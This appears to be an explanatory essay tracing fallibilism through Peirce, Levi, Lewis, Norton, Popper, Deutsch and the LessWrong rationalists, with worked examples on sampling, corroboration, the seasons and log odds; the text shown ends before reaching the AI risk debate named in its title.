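# Fallibilism from Peirce and Popper to the debate over AI risk

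## Peirce's doctrine and how later philosophers restated it

Fallibilism is the doctrine that any belief could be mistaken, however well supported it is. The American logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the name, but Adam Leite's *Fallibilism* traces the idea back to the ancient skeptic Philo of Larissa and perhaps to David Hume. Today most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and good grounds for belief, call themselves fallibilists. They agree less about what is fallible (a belief, a person, a piece of evidence, a claim to know) and about what people should do differently once they accept fallibilism.

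Infallibilism is the view that a person knows something only if their grounds rule out every possibility of error. Skepticism is the view that we have no knowledge, or no justified belief, in some area or at all. If infallibilism is true and no grounds ever rule out every possibility of error, then nobody knows anything. So a fallibilist who holds that people know things has to reject infallibilism, as most fallibilists do.

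Fallibilism holds that any belief could be mistaken. People often confuse this with cruder claims, such as that all beliefs are false. The belief that Australia has at least a thousand kangaroos is true, but it is still fallible. Stephen Hetherington, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, criticizes commentators who argue that scientific theories are only theories, hence fallible, hence false. Fallibilism also goes further than the commonplace that people sometimes err, because people who err could still hold a few beliefs that could not possibly be wrong, and fallibilists deny that there are any such beliefs. Fallibilism is most easily confused with skepticism, which also starts from the possibility of error but concludes that we lack knowledge. Fallibilists conclude instead that our knowledge is open to correction, or "always provisional", as the Routledge Encyclopedia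 of Philosophy puts it.

According to Hetherington, a careful thinker could always find room for a reasonable doubt, however sure people actually feel.

### Judging the whole from a sample

Peirce gave his main argument in a manuscript of the 1890s, published after his death in his *Collected Papers*. He held that when we reason about the world at large, we look at some cases and judge the rest by them. *Peirce's Fallibilism* (Okwenna, 2021) describes this step as a projection from particular cases to the whole class, and this projection introduces the uncertainty. Peirce concluded that reasoning can never give us absolute certainty, exactitude or universality.

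A modern calculation shows how large the gap is. Suppose someone draws 1,000 balls at random from an enormous bag, and every one is white. If a fraction *p* of the balls in the bag are some other colour, the chance of drawing 1,000 white balls in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), which is about 0.003. So at the 95% confidence level that statisticians commonly use, the sample is consistent with any exception rate up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 in every million balls. The limit falls to about 0.03% after 10,000 white draws and about 0.0003% after a million, but it reaches zero only if every ball is drawn, and nobody can observe every case in nature.

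The person drawing can estimate only a range for *p*, with a confidence level below 100%. They also cannot establish that all the balls are white, because a bag with one black ball in a million would give the same all-white run 99.9% of the time. These limits apply even when the draws are random and the bag stays the same. Extending a physical law to next year is harder, because a physicist cannot randomly sample next year's events.

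Peirce argued that no other source of belief gives certainty either, as Okwenna recounts. Someone has to judge by ordinary reasoning whether a revelation is genuine. As for supposedly innate truths, such as the axioms of geometry, people have held many of them with complete confidence and been wrong. Direct experience by itself affirms nothing, and anyone who puts it into a judgment is already interpreting it. Deduction carries truth from premises to conclusion, but nobody can be certain of having made no slip on the way. Peirce needs this last point if his fallibilism is to cover mathematics, because the argument from samples does not apply there. *Charles S. Peirce's Universal Fallibilism* (2000), a doctoral dissertation from Saint Louis University, interprets him as intending to include mathematics.

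### The road of inquiry

Peirce considered the objection that a gap of 0.3% is too small to matter. He answered that a thinker who treats very strong evidence as certainty will have no way to accommodate facts that do not fit, and so will discard them. He therefore gave inquirers the rule "do not block the way of inquiry". He listed four ways of breaking it: asserting something absolutely, declaring that something can never be known, declaring some element of science ultimate and inexplicable, and declaring that a law has reached its last and perfect form. Skeptics break the rule as well as dogmatists, since both declare further inquiry pointless.

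In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, part of the same manuscript, Peirce takes his best example from a joke by the humorist G. H. Derby, who published mock lectures on astronomy in a San Diego newspaper. Derby suspected that when the sun stood still at Joshua's command in the Bible, it might have "wiggled" a little while Joshua was not looking. Peirce asked whether particles might also swerve from the laws of mechanics by less than anyone can measure. He wrote that nobody has a right to deny it, because the denial would be a claim to perfectly exact knowledge.

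Conversely, Peirce argued that nobody has a right to explain a particular observation by saying that a particle swerved for no reason. The only excuse for supposing something unseen is that it explains what we see, and calling an event a random irregularity gives up on explaining it. A scientist may, however, explain a general pattern by a mass of irregularities, as physicists explain the behaviour of a gas by molecules flying about in every direction.

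Peirce went on to claim that nature contains some spontaneity, and he credited fallibilism with revealing it. This gives fallibilism too much credit. The possibility of error left the hypothesis open, but to make it believable he needed a further premise, that laws can never produce variety where there was none before. A determinist can answer that the variety was already there in the starting conditions.

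Admitting that a belief may be wrong is also different from doubting it. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes tried to rebuild knowledge by doubting everything he could conceive to be false. Peirce attacked this method in 1868, in "Some Consequences of Four Incapacities". "The Importance of Being Earnest", a study of his remarks on skepticism, calls Descartes's complete doubt "faked scepticism". In the sequel to his 1868 paper, "Grounds of Validity of the Laws of Logic", Peirce declined to address "men in any state of fictitious doubt whatever". He later spoke of "paper" doubts, because writing down that you doubt something does not make you doubt it. Peirce held that real doubt comes from outside, usually as a surprise, and that people cannot produce it at will, just as they cannot surprise themselves.

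### Isaac Levi's objection

This left Peirce awkwardly committed to saying both that every belief is open to revision and that an inquirer has to start from the beliefs he happens to have and does not doubt. What you do not doubt, Peirce wrote, "you must and do regard as infallible, absolute truth".

The American philosopher Isaac Levi turned this into a charge of inconsistency in 1980. As Kenneth Boyd, in *Levi’s Challenge and Peirce’s Theory/Practice Distinction*, sets it out, Levi found three claims in Peirce that cannot all be true:

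- Any belief may need revising.
- Everyone should treat every logically possible error as a serious possibility, at all times. Levi called this "categorical fallibilism".
- What a person knows settles which possibilities are serious for that person.

In Levi's example, it is logically possible that a tossed coin will fly off towards Alpha Centauri, but someone who knows about coins does not take that possibility seriously. Under categorical fallibilism he must take it seriously, so he does not know that the coin will come down. By the same reasoning, he does not know anything else he thought he knew about the world. Only logic, set theory and mathematics still count as knowledge, because error there is not even logically possible, and on Levi's account those truths cannot be revised. So nothing that still counts as knowledge is revisable, and the claim that any belief may need revising fails.

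Levi's solution was to drop categorical fallibilism and keep revisability. A person can be certain of something today, give its falsehood no weight, and still find good reason to abandon it next year, because certainty concerns only what he now treats as possible, and a surprise may change that. Levi thought Peirce had recognized this for practical life but had held the opposite for science, where the inquirer must stand ready to "dump his whole cart-load of beliefs" when experience goes against them.

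Boyd, drawing on Elizabeth Cooke, another interpreter of Peirce, rejects this split between practice and science. He argues that if science contains only hypotheses, calling them fallible adds nothing, because everyone already understands hypotheses to be fallible. The scientist would also have to entertain in the laboratory the same paper doubts that Peirce mocked in Descartes. Cheryl Misak had drawn the split differently. On her account, we do not doubt our beliefs, but we can never know that we know, since the final opinion "does not glow in the dark". Boyd answers that this only reintroduces paper doubts about whether we know that we know, and that if doubting the belief itself was idle, there is no reason to take these doubts seriously.

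His own reply on Peirce's behalf distinguishes two senses of "should". As a matter of good reasoning, people should grant every logical possibility of error, in the laboratory and out of it, but in practice they should not bother. For Peirce a belief is a habit of action, and a bare possibility of error changes nobody's habits, so someone who dwells on it wastes time but breaks no rule of reasoning.

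Boyd's reading makes Peirce consistent, but it has to take literally a very narrow notion of science, from which Peirce excluded even chemists who study only dyestuffs, because they have a practical aim. It is also unclear what granting a possibility amounts to if it makes no difference to what a person does. This is awkward for Peirce, who held that two beliefs leading to the same actions are the same belief. Levi's solution is simpler but gives up more, since his inquirer does rule out some errors for now. The two views hardly differ about conduct. On both, the bare thought that one could be wrong is no reason to act otherwise, and a sensible inquirer changes course in response to a particular surprise.

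### What exactly is fallible?

Later philosophers mostly did not discuss Peirce's particles and tried instead to say what is fallible. The usual answer is the justification, meaning whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold as true. Leite gives the standard definition, on which a justification is fallible if someone could have it and the belief could still be false. Fallibilism about justification is then the thesis that no belief ever has more than a fallible justification.

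Valid reasoning does not remove this fallibility. Hetherington imagines a man who believes that he is a living, breathing Superman and infers that he is alive. The inference is valid, but his grounds for the premise are poor, and the argument cannot make the conclusion more secure than those grounds.

Mathematics makes trouble for the definition. The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 could not be false, so nobody could have any evidence for it, however bad, and be wrong. A child who learned it by rote from a hopeless teacher would turn out to have infallible grounds. Philosophers have tried two repairs:

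- Susan Haack, in a paper of 1979 that Okwenna summarises, made fallibilism a thesis about people and their capacity for knowledge. The sum cannot be false, but the person doing it can go wrong.
- Hetherington locates the fault in the way the person arrived at the belief. A justification is fallible if it comes from a general way of forming beliefs that sometimes yields false ones. The child's method was to repeat what the teacher said, and the teacher was wrong about much else. A proof by an expert is fallible on the same ground, because experts botch proofs.

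Hetherington and Baron Reed had made a related proposal, that a belief is fallible knowledge if it could have failed to be knowledge for one reason or another. Leite objects that people who speak of fallible knowledge in mathematics have in mind some gap between the evidence and the truth, and no one has fully explained what such a gap would be. Hetherington's appeal to methods has a separate problem, because a method's reliability depends on how broadly one defines it. For example, "adding small numbers" has a far better record than "doing arithmetic".

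Restricting the doctrine avoids the whole problem. A person might be a fallibilist about everything learned through the senses but exempt mathematical reasoning, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats fallibilism as primarily a doctrine about natural science. The restriction matters little to someone interested only in claims about the world. Peirce would have refused it, since declaring a subject immune from error is one of his four ways of blocking the road of inquiry.

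### "I know it, but I might be wrong"

The version of fallibilism that most contemporary philosophers debate holds that a person can know something on grounds that do not guarantee its truth, although what they know must still be true. In Leite's example, ordinary people plainly know who the president is, even though their evidence does not rule out that the president died in the past five minutes.

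David Lewis, a leading American philosopher of the late twentieth century, thought fallibilism sounded crazy. In *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026), John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, quotes Lewis's plea to contented fallibilists to listen afresh to the sentence "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possible sources of error." Lewis thought skepticism was mad too, and called fallibilism "the less intrusive madness" of the two. To avoid both, he proposed that a person knows something when his evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those he may properly ignore. A man can then know that there is no cat in his study without ruling out a demon that makes cats invisible. Lewis gave eight rules for what may and may not be ignored. One forbids ignoring whatever is actually the case, and that rule alone guarantees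 that only truths are known. Norton replies that we can find out what is actually the case only through evidence that might mislead us, so the rules cannot provide the infallibility Lewis wanted.

Fallibilism sounds worse in the first person. If it is true, people should apparently be free to say "I know it, but I might be wrong", yet anyone who says this seems to take back the claim to know. Some fallibilists answer that the sentence can be true and is merely odd to say, because claiming to know something suggests to others that the matter is closed. *Concessive Knowledge Attributions Cannot Be Explained Pragmatically* (2022) argues against that answer. Leite prefers Jason Stanley's answer, which is that "I might be wrong" ordinarily means something like "for all I know, it is false". That contradicts "I know it", so the sentence is false and fallibilists don't have to defend it. They can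 instead say "I know it, but my evidence does not guarantee it", which will sound contradictory only to someone who is already an infallibilist.

In *Possibly False Knowledge*, Alex Worsnip (2015) defends a bolder fallibilism. He agrees that "I know that the capital is Pretoria, but it might be Johannesburg" is false whenever anyone says it. However, he denies that knowledge excludes the possibility of error. On his account, claims about what is possible concern a set of possible situations, and each assertion narrows that set. Saying "I know that the capital is Pretoria" removes every situation in which the capital is somewhere else, so none is left that could make "it might be Johannesburg" true. The conflict arises because the speaker has said that he knows. If he had known without saying so, "it might be Johannesburg" could have been true when he said it.

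Worsnip's evidence is that it sounds natural to say "I think I know the answer, Pretoria, but it might be Johannesburg." If "it might be Johannesburg" implied "I do not know that it is Pretoria", the speaker would in effect be saying "I think I know, but I do not know", which is absurd. Since the original sentence does not sound absurd, he concludes that the implication fails and that people can know things that are, for them, possibly false.

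Adam Marushak, in *Fallibilism and Consequence*, accepts nearly all of this but rejects the last step. That step moves from the claim that "possibly not" does not imply "I do not know" to the claim that "I know" does not imply "not possibly not". It relies on contraposition, the classical rule that if A implies B, then not-B implies not-A. Several logicians have proposed other accounts of implication for words like "might", and on at least one of them the natural sentence stays natural while "I know" still excludes "possibly not". Marushak doubts that facts about the word "might" offer any straightforward way to prove or refute fallibilism. He seems to be right, since both sides can hear what Lewis heard and still disagree about what it shows.

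### Fallible support and fallible knowledge

Norton thinks the quarrel comes from asking about knowledge at all. In *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025), he locates fallibility in the relation between evidence and conclusion. An inductive argument is by definition one whose conclusion could be false even if its premises are true; if the premises ruled that out, it would be deductive. Experience can support claims about the world only inductively. (Karl Popper, also a fallibilist, denied that it supports them at all.) On Norton's account, even a flawless reasoner with perfect eyesight could reach a false conclusion from true premises, as could anyone drawing white balls from Peirce's bag.

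Epistemologists, by contrast, ask about a state of mind, and they keep the requirement that what a person knows must be true. Norton objects that we can check whether this requirement holds only by checking the evidence again. He imagines a Library of Truth that holds every truth about the world of which we are certain, and the library is empty. He would therefore drop the requirement and call a result scientific knowledge if the evidence for it is strong. Physicists already count general relativity as knowledge, though they widely expect it to fail at very small scales.

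Norton accepts the consequence that some knowledge will be false, but his argument for accepting it is weaker than his account of induction. He demands a definition of knowledge that lets us pick out which results of science qualify, and he holds that a truth requirement makes that impossible. But a fallibilist doesn't need certainty about which results qualify and can pick them out fallibly. If strong evidence is enough for knowing that the earth orbits the sun, it may also be enough for knowing that one knows it. Leite makes this point, arguing that a fallibilist theory only has to apply the same standard at both levels.

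Norton does better with lotteries, which Leite considers arguably the most important unsolved problem for fallible knowledge. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, someone who holds one ticket has evidence that it is 99.9999% likely to lose. Yet it seems wrong to say before the draw that he knows it will lose, although people claim to know plenty of things on weaker evidence. If he did know it, he could know the same of every other ticket and combine this knowledge to conclude that no ticket wins, which is false. Norton follows Hume's maxim that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. The evidence strongly supports the claim that any given ticket will lose but refutes the claim that all of them will. A person who believes each claim only as far as the evidence supports it has no contradiction to explain and never has to say at what point strong support becomes knowledge.

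## Popper's critical rationalism and Deutsch's optimism

Norton thinks people should believe each claim only as far as the evidence supports it. Karl Popper (1902–1994), a Viennese philosopher who spent most of his career at the London School of Economics, denied that evidence ever supports a theory. He accepted Hume's argument that no number of observed cases gives grounds for a conclusion about unobserved ones. Most philosophers have looked for a flaw in that argument because science seems to depend on such conclusions, but Popper thought science could do without them. In his view, which he called critical rationalism, people gain knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses, without ever proving any of them.

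### Guessing and refuting

Popper started from the logical point that observation can refute a general claim but never prove one. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but a million white swans cannot prove it, just as a run of white balls could not prove that everything in Peirce's bag was white.

Popper summed up the growth of knowledge as P1 → TT → EE → P2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, P1 is an initial problem, TT is a tentative theory, EE is the attempt to eliminate errors, and P2 is the further problems that result.

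The study of Mercury's orbit illustrates this method. The orbit slowly rotates, and nineteenth-century astronomers found that it rotates about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier guessed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Astronomers searched for Vulcan but never found it, so the problem remained. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounted for the extra 43 arcseconds. The theory also predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight more than Newtonian physics allowed, and British astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919. General relativity survived this test but left physicists with the new problem of reconciling it with quantum theory.

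Popper called a theory's record of surviving severe tests its corroboration, and he held that this is not a probability of truth. A test is severe when the theory makes a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would expect to fail. Popper contrasted Einstein's theory, which made such predictions, with those of the psychoanalysts Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He thought a follower of either psychoanalyst could explain equally easily why one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dives in to save it, so neither theory made a risky prediction. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later objected that Popper had invented the case, and that Freud had named an observation that would refute him, namely phobias in people with normal sexual lives.

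### Blaming something else

Refuting a theory is harder than the swan example suggests. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist never tests a hypothesis in isolation, and in 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to our beliefs as a whole. A theory T usually yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions A, such as assumptions about the instruments or about which planets exist. If the prediction fails, it follows only that T and A are not both true.

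Astronomers had already faced this choice with Uranus. Its orbit didn't match Newton's theory, but John Couch Adams and Le Verrier blamed the assumption that no planet lay beyond it. They calculated where such a planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune there. Popper counted this as a severe test that Newton's theory had passed. His former student Imre Lakatos thought that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have blamed the earth's atmosphere, or an asteroid belt hiding the planet, before they blamed Newton's theory. Most physicists did keep the theory for decades after the searches for Vulcan failed, which supports his view.

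Popper had anticipated the difficulty and answered it with a rule, which Frederick (2020) defends in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*. Scientists may revise an auxiliary assumption only if the revision solves some problem besides removing the contradiction. Ideally, it should also yield new predictions that survive testing. The proposal of Neptune met this standard, whereas simply declaring Uranus an exception to Newton's laws would not have. But when Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, it looked as promising as Neptune had. Scientists can use the rule to decide which revisions are worth trying, but they still have to find out which assumption is false.

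The observation may also be wrong. Popper compared scientists who accept an observation to a jury. A jury's verdict settles the case for now, but a later court may overturn it. Lakatos complained that scientists could then reject a true theory because of a false observation. Frederick replies that they can test the observation too. For example, if they observe that a glass contains water, they can check whether the liquid behaves as water does in further experiments.

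In 1925 the American physicist Dayton Miller announced an experimental result that contradicted special relativity. Popper admired Einstein for saying at once that he would give up the theory if the result held. But Einstein then wrote, in a passage Norton quotes in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper’s Anti-inductivism* (2026), that there was "as good as no probability at all" that Miller was right. He offered to bet on it. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, a contemporary of Popper's, had argued that scientists never know the refuting evidence for certain and have to judge how probable it is. Einstein was making that kind of judgment. Refutation is therefore fallible in practice, as proof is, even though the two differ sharply in logic.

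### Why act on the best-tested theory?

The American philosopher of science Wesley Salmon raised a more damaging objection in *Rational Prediction* (1981). He tells of a physicist on a plane waiting for take-off who predicted that a boy's helium balloon would move forwards when the plane accelerated. A stewardess bet him a miniature bottle of Scotch that it would not, and she lost. A scientist who makes a prediction only to test a theory can learn as much from a false one as from a true one, but someone who has to act on a prediction needs it to be true.

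Popper insisted that corroboration is only a record of a theory's past performance and predicts nothing. But any number of generalisations fit everything observed so far and imply different futures. "Dropped stones fall" has survived every test, and so has "dropped stones fall until midnight tonight and rise afterwards". If surviving tests gives us a reason to trust the first claim tomorrow, then past success supports a conclusion about the future, which Popper denied. Otherwise, he cannot explain why a sensible person prefers the first claim.

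Popper and his defenders made several replies:

- John Watkins, a follower of Popper, said that a person who has to choose should pick the better corroborated theory because he has "nothing else to go on". Salmon answered that he could toss a coin, or pick the theory with fewer letters in it.
- Popper said that nothing is more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion, and that the best-tested theory is the one that comes out of it best. Salmon answered that if no method has any justification, a believer in fortune cookies can say the same of fortune cookies.
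- *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) considers aircraft designers. If they ignored the best theories of aerodynamics, there would be an unexplained discrepancy between their reasons for the design and the best account of the air in which the plane will fly.
- Alan Musgrave, once Popper's research assistant, argues in *How Popper [Might Have] Solved the Problem of Induction* that the objection assumes people may reasonably believe only what they can justify. Popper rejected that assumption.

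The aircraft reply is the most useful of these because it identifies the flaw in the theory about midnight, which doesn't explain why midnight should matter. But Salmon could still ask why a design with an unexplained discrepancy is more likely to crash, and that is hard to answer without citing how such designs have performed in the past.

Frederick takes the objection seriously and concludes that Popper should have been more consistent. He thinks acting on the best-tested theory is rationally permitted but not required. Galileo built a telescope although the best optical theory of the day ruled one out, and Edison made an electric light that experts had declared impossible. Frederick adds that there are better ways to try to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies than jumping from a tenth-storey window. He is surely right, but only because we expect the jumper to fall, and he leaves us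 no reason to expect that.

Salmon seems to have won this argument. Norton points out that climate scientists could hardly ask governments to act on a forecast whose only merit was that nobody had refuted it yet. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, some of Popper's followers, including Watkins and Musgrave, brought back forms of justification. A fallibilist does not need Popper's stricter view anyway. Peirce and Norton both hold that any theory may be false but that evidence can favour one theory over another.

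### Truth without certainty

Popper gave up certainty but kept objective truth, by which he meant agreement with the facts. In his lecture *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance* he argued that the idea of error contains the idea of truth, because to err is to fall short of the truth. He repeated the argument in his 1961 addendum to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, where he also wrote that the quest for certainty, or even for high probability, is a mistake, but that the quest for truth is not. So "we may all be wrong" does not imply "no opinion is truer than another".

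In the lecture, Popper also criticized the habit of asking where a claim comes from. Suppose *The Times* reports that the prime minister is returning to London early. To find the ultimate source, a reader would have to question the editor, then the person who took the telephone call, then whoever made it, and every answer would raise new questions. A reader who really doubted the report would ring the prime minister's office instead. Popper proposed replacing the question of which sources are reliable with "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" An inconsistency shows that something in a theory is false, although no test can show that the theory is true.

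He also wanted to say that science gets closer to the truth, even when it replaces one false theory with another. He proposed in 1963 that a theory is closer to the truth than its rival if it has more true consequences and no more false ones, or fewer false ones and no fewer true ones. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that no false theory can meet this condition. For example, "there are nine planets" is false, since there are eight. Adding the truth that Jupiter is the largest planet also adds a false consequence, "there are nine planets and Jupiter is the largest". Removing a false consequence likewise always removes a true one. Popper admitted the mistake but kept the idea as an informal guide, and it remains plausible that Einstein's theory is closer to the truth than Newton's.

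### Small reforms and unpredictable history

Popper took the same approach to politics. He asked how people can organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers do little damage. He preferred this to the traditional question, "Who should rule?", because any authority may turn out badly. For policy he recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government pursues one specific goal at a time, watches for unintended effects and corrects them. If it changes everything at once, it cannot tell which measure did the harm.

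This practical lesson does follow from fallibilism, since people who may be wrong have a reason to prefer steps they can reverse. That reason is not always decisive, because some problems grow while reformers move slowly, and some small steps are irreversible, such as the release of cane toads in Australia in 1935.

Popper used the growth of knowledge to argue against historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end. He attributed this belief to Marx. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument he gave in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history.

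The argument depends on the second premise. Popper defended it by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". An article in Mises Wire explains that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it. This reasoning rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but still allows predictions that someone will make one, and roughly when. In 1990, for example, the planners of the Human Genome Project could not have written out the sequence of human DNA, but they expected to read it within 15 years, and the project announced its completion in 2003.

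Popper granted that his argument allows many forecasts. It rules out predictions of history only to the extent that new knowledge may affect what happens. Economists can still say what will follow if certain conditions hold, and Popper thought most predictions in natural science have this conditional form. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system, unlike any society, is isolated and repeats its motions. He also accepted that trends exist and are useful to notice, but he warned that a trend may reverse when the conditions behind it change, so a forecaster has to say what those conditions are.

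Popper's argument also doesn't rule out estimating the odds that someone will find a solution. A doctor can think a vaccine likely within ten years without knowing how it will work. Such estimates may be poor, but the argument doesn't show that they are. It also doesn't support certainty that a discovery will come in time any more than it supports certainty that none will.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

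David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, adopted Popper's account of knowledge and made explanation central to it. Testability alone is a weak requirement. As Norton observes, psychics who offer to help the police with murder cases make predictions that can fail, yet nobody calls them scientists for that reason. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch adds the requirement that a good explanation be hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil its account of what it is supposed to explain.

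Deutsch's example is the Greek myth that explains the seasons. Hades, the god of the underworld, abducts Persephone and releases her on condition that she return for part of every year. Whenever she is back with him, her mother Demeter, the goddess of the harvest, grieves, and the earth turns cold and barren. A storyteller could replace the grief with anger, or Persephone with some other captive, and explain winter just as well.

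The modern explanation is much less flexible. The earth's axis tilts by 23.4 degrees, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. London lies at 51.5 degrees north, so the noon sun there is 90 − 51.5 + 23.4 = 61.9 degrees above the horizon at midsummer and 90 − 51.5 − 23.4 = 15.1 degrees at midwinter. If we ignore the atmosphere, the sunlight reaching level ground is proportional to the sine of that angle, so London gets about 3.4 times as much at noon at midsummer as at midwinter. With a tilt of 10 degrees, the ratio would be about 1.6.

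The tilt theory also implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter. A Greek who learned this could have saved the myth by saying that Demeter chills only the places near her. If the seasons had been the same everywhere, astronomers could not have saved the tilt theory so easily.

Norton complains that Popper judges a hypothesis partly by its history, because Popper counts it as a contrivance if the scientist already knew the facts it was meant to fit. Deutsch's standard improves on Popper's rule about rescues on this point, because anyone can judge whether an explanation is hard to vary by looking at the explanation itself.

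The standard also rules out the theory that stones will rise after midnight, since its author could as easily have chosen one o'clock. It does not fully answer Salmon, who would ask why explanations that are hard to vary should predict better. Such explanations can be false. Newton's theory was very hard to vary, but its prediction of Mercury's orbit was wrong.

### Optimism and its limits

Deutsch's best-known principle is that "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." He argues that if no law of physics forbids a change people want to make in the physical world, they could make it if they knew how. Every problem that physics permits us to solve can therefore be solved with the right knowledge. Deutsch calls this optimism, though in the ninth chapter of his book he describes it as "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success".

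One objection is that people also fail for lack of money, time or goodwill. Deutsch can answer that knowledge includes knowing how to raise money and how to restrain people of ill will. He has no similar answer about time, but he does not claim one. He says that we fail because we "did not know enough, in time". Plague was a soluble problem in the fourteenth century, since no law of physics prevented doctors from curing it with antibiotics. The Black Death still killed a third or more of Europe's people, because nobody isolated streptomycin, the first antibiotic to work well against plague, until the 1940s.

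In New York Moves, Deutsch illustrates the principle with a traditional story. A prisoner sentenced to death wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's favourite horse to talk within a year. He tells another prisoner that a lot can happen in a year: the king might die, he himself might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch counts him as an optimist because he stays open to possibilities he cannot foresee, though Deutsch concedes that the prisoner may never find a way out.

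The principle is also hard to test. One can blame any failure on a lack of knowledge, and no observation could show otherwise. The principle therefore does little to explain why one attempt failed and another succeeded. It works better as advice, close to Peirce's rule against declaring anything unknowable. Someone who believes a problem is soluble has a reason to keep working on it, but no estimate of how long it will take.

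In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that he expects progress to continue, and he mentions this separately from the principle. The expectation needs its own evidence, because people could solve very few problems even if every problem is soluble. When Horgan asks what worries him most, Deutsch answers that people with evil ideologies may hold weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody has a plan for defending everyone else. People had to learn how to build those weapons. The principle implies that they can also learn how to build a defence, if one is possible, but it does not predict which they will learn first.

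## How rationalists turned fallibilism into rules for belief

Popper and Deutsch urge people to criticise their theories, but both refuse to say how probable any theory is. The rationalists, a community around the website LessWrong who study how to reason better, do assign probabilities to theories. They have little to do with the older philosophers of that name, who trusted reason over experience. Much of the community's shared doctrine comes from essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who founded the site in 2009. He is a Bayesian, which means he thinks people should hold beliefs as credences, or probabilities between 0 and 1, and use Bayes' rule to update them on evidence.

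### No credence of 0 or 1

In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008), Yudkowsky restated fallibilism as a rule about numbers: nobody should hold any belief with a credence of exactly 0 or 1. On the usual scale, 1 looks only a tiny step beyond 0.9999. He argues that this is an accident of the scale, and that odds give a better picture. The odds on a claim with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a credence of 0.9 is the same as odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule is also simplest in odds:

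new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose someone rolls a die out of sight, and a bell rings 20% of the time when the die shows a 1 and 10% of the time when it shows anything else. The odds on a 1 start at 1 to 5. If the bell rings, they double to 2 to 5, which is a probability of 2/7, or about 29%.

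Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so a given piece of evidence moves the log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by the same amount wherever they start. Yudkowsky follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in measuring log odds in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds.

| Credence | Odds | Log odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 decibels |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | about 20 decibels |
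| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | about 40 decibels |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

Going from 0.99 to 0.9999 therefore takes about as much evidence as going from 0.5 to 0.99. In both cases, the evidence must be about a hundred times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. No finite number of such steps reaches 1. Someone who starts at 1 can never move away from it, because infinite odds stay infinite after any finite evidence against the claim. That person has blocked the way of inquiry, which Peirce warned against. The statistician Dennis Lindley called a similar rule Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

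The rule excludes Levi's inquirer, who is certain of something today but may find good reason to abandon it next year. Bayes' rule cannot revise a certainty, so Levi needed separate rules for giving one up.

Lindley exempted the truths of logic from the rule against probabilities of 0 and 1, but Yudkowsky does not. This conflicts with standard probability theory, in which "it will rain tomorrow or it will not" has a probability of exactly 1, and the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 1. Yudkowsky replies that a die might land on its edge, or a meteor might hit it. That shows only that a list of outcomes may be incomplete, and adding "anything else" completes it. He dislikes this remedy but has no replacement, and he admits that mathematicians would have to rederive some theorems. The rule is easier to defend as advice about matters of fact.

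### Humility and shades of grey

Announcing a credence below 1 takes no effort. In *The Proper Use of Humility* (2006), Yudkowsky complains that people meet every counterargument with "of course I could be wrong" and then carry on as before. He thinks humility means taking specific steps in advance to guard against one's own errors. An engineer who is sure her machine will not fail still builds in a fail-safe, and a sensible student checks his answers. A student who hands in his test unchecked, on the grounds that no amount of checking would make him certain, admits his fallibility just as fully but will probably get a lower mark.

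Peirce and Levi gave people no reason to act merely because they could be wrong. But the engineer also has evidence about how far to trust her own confidence, because other engineers have been sure of machines that then failed. If one in 200 such machines fails, a reliable fail-safe is worth buying whenever it costs less than 1/200 of the damage a failure would do.

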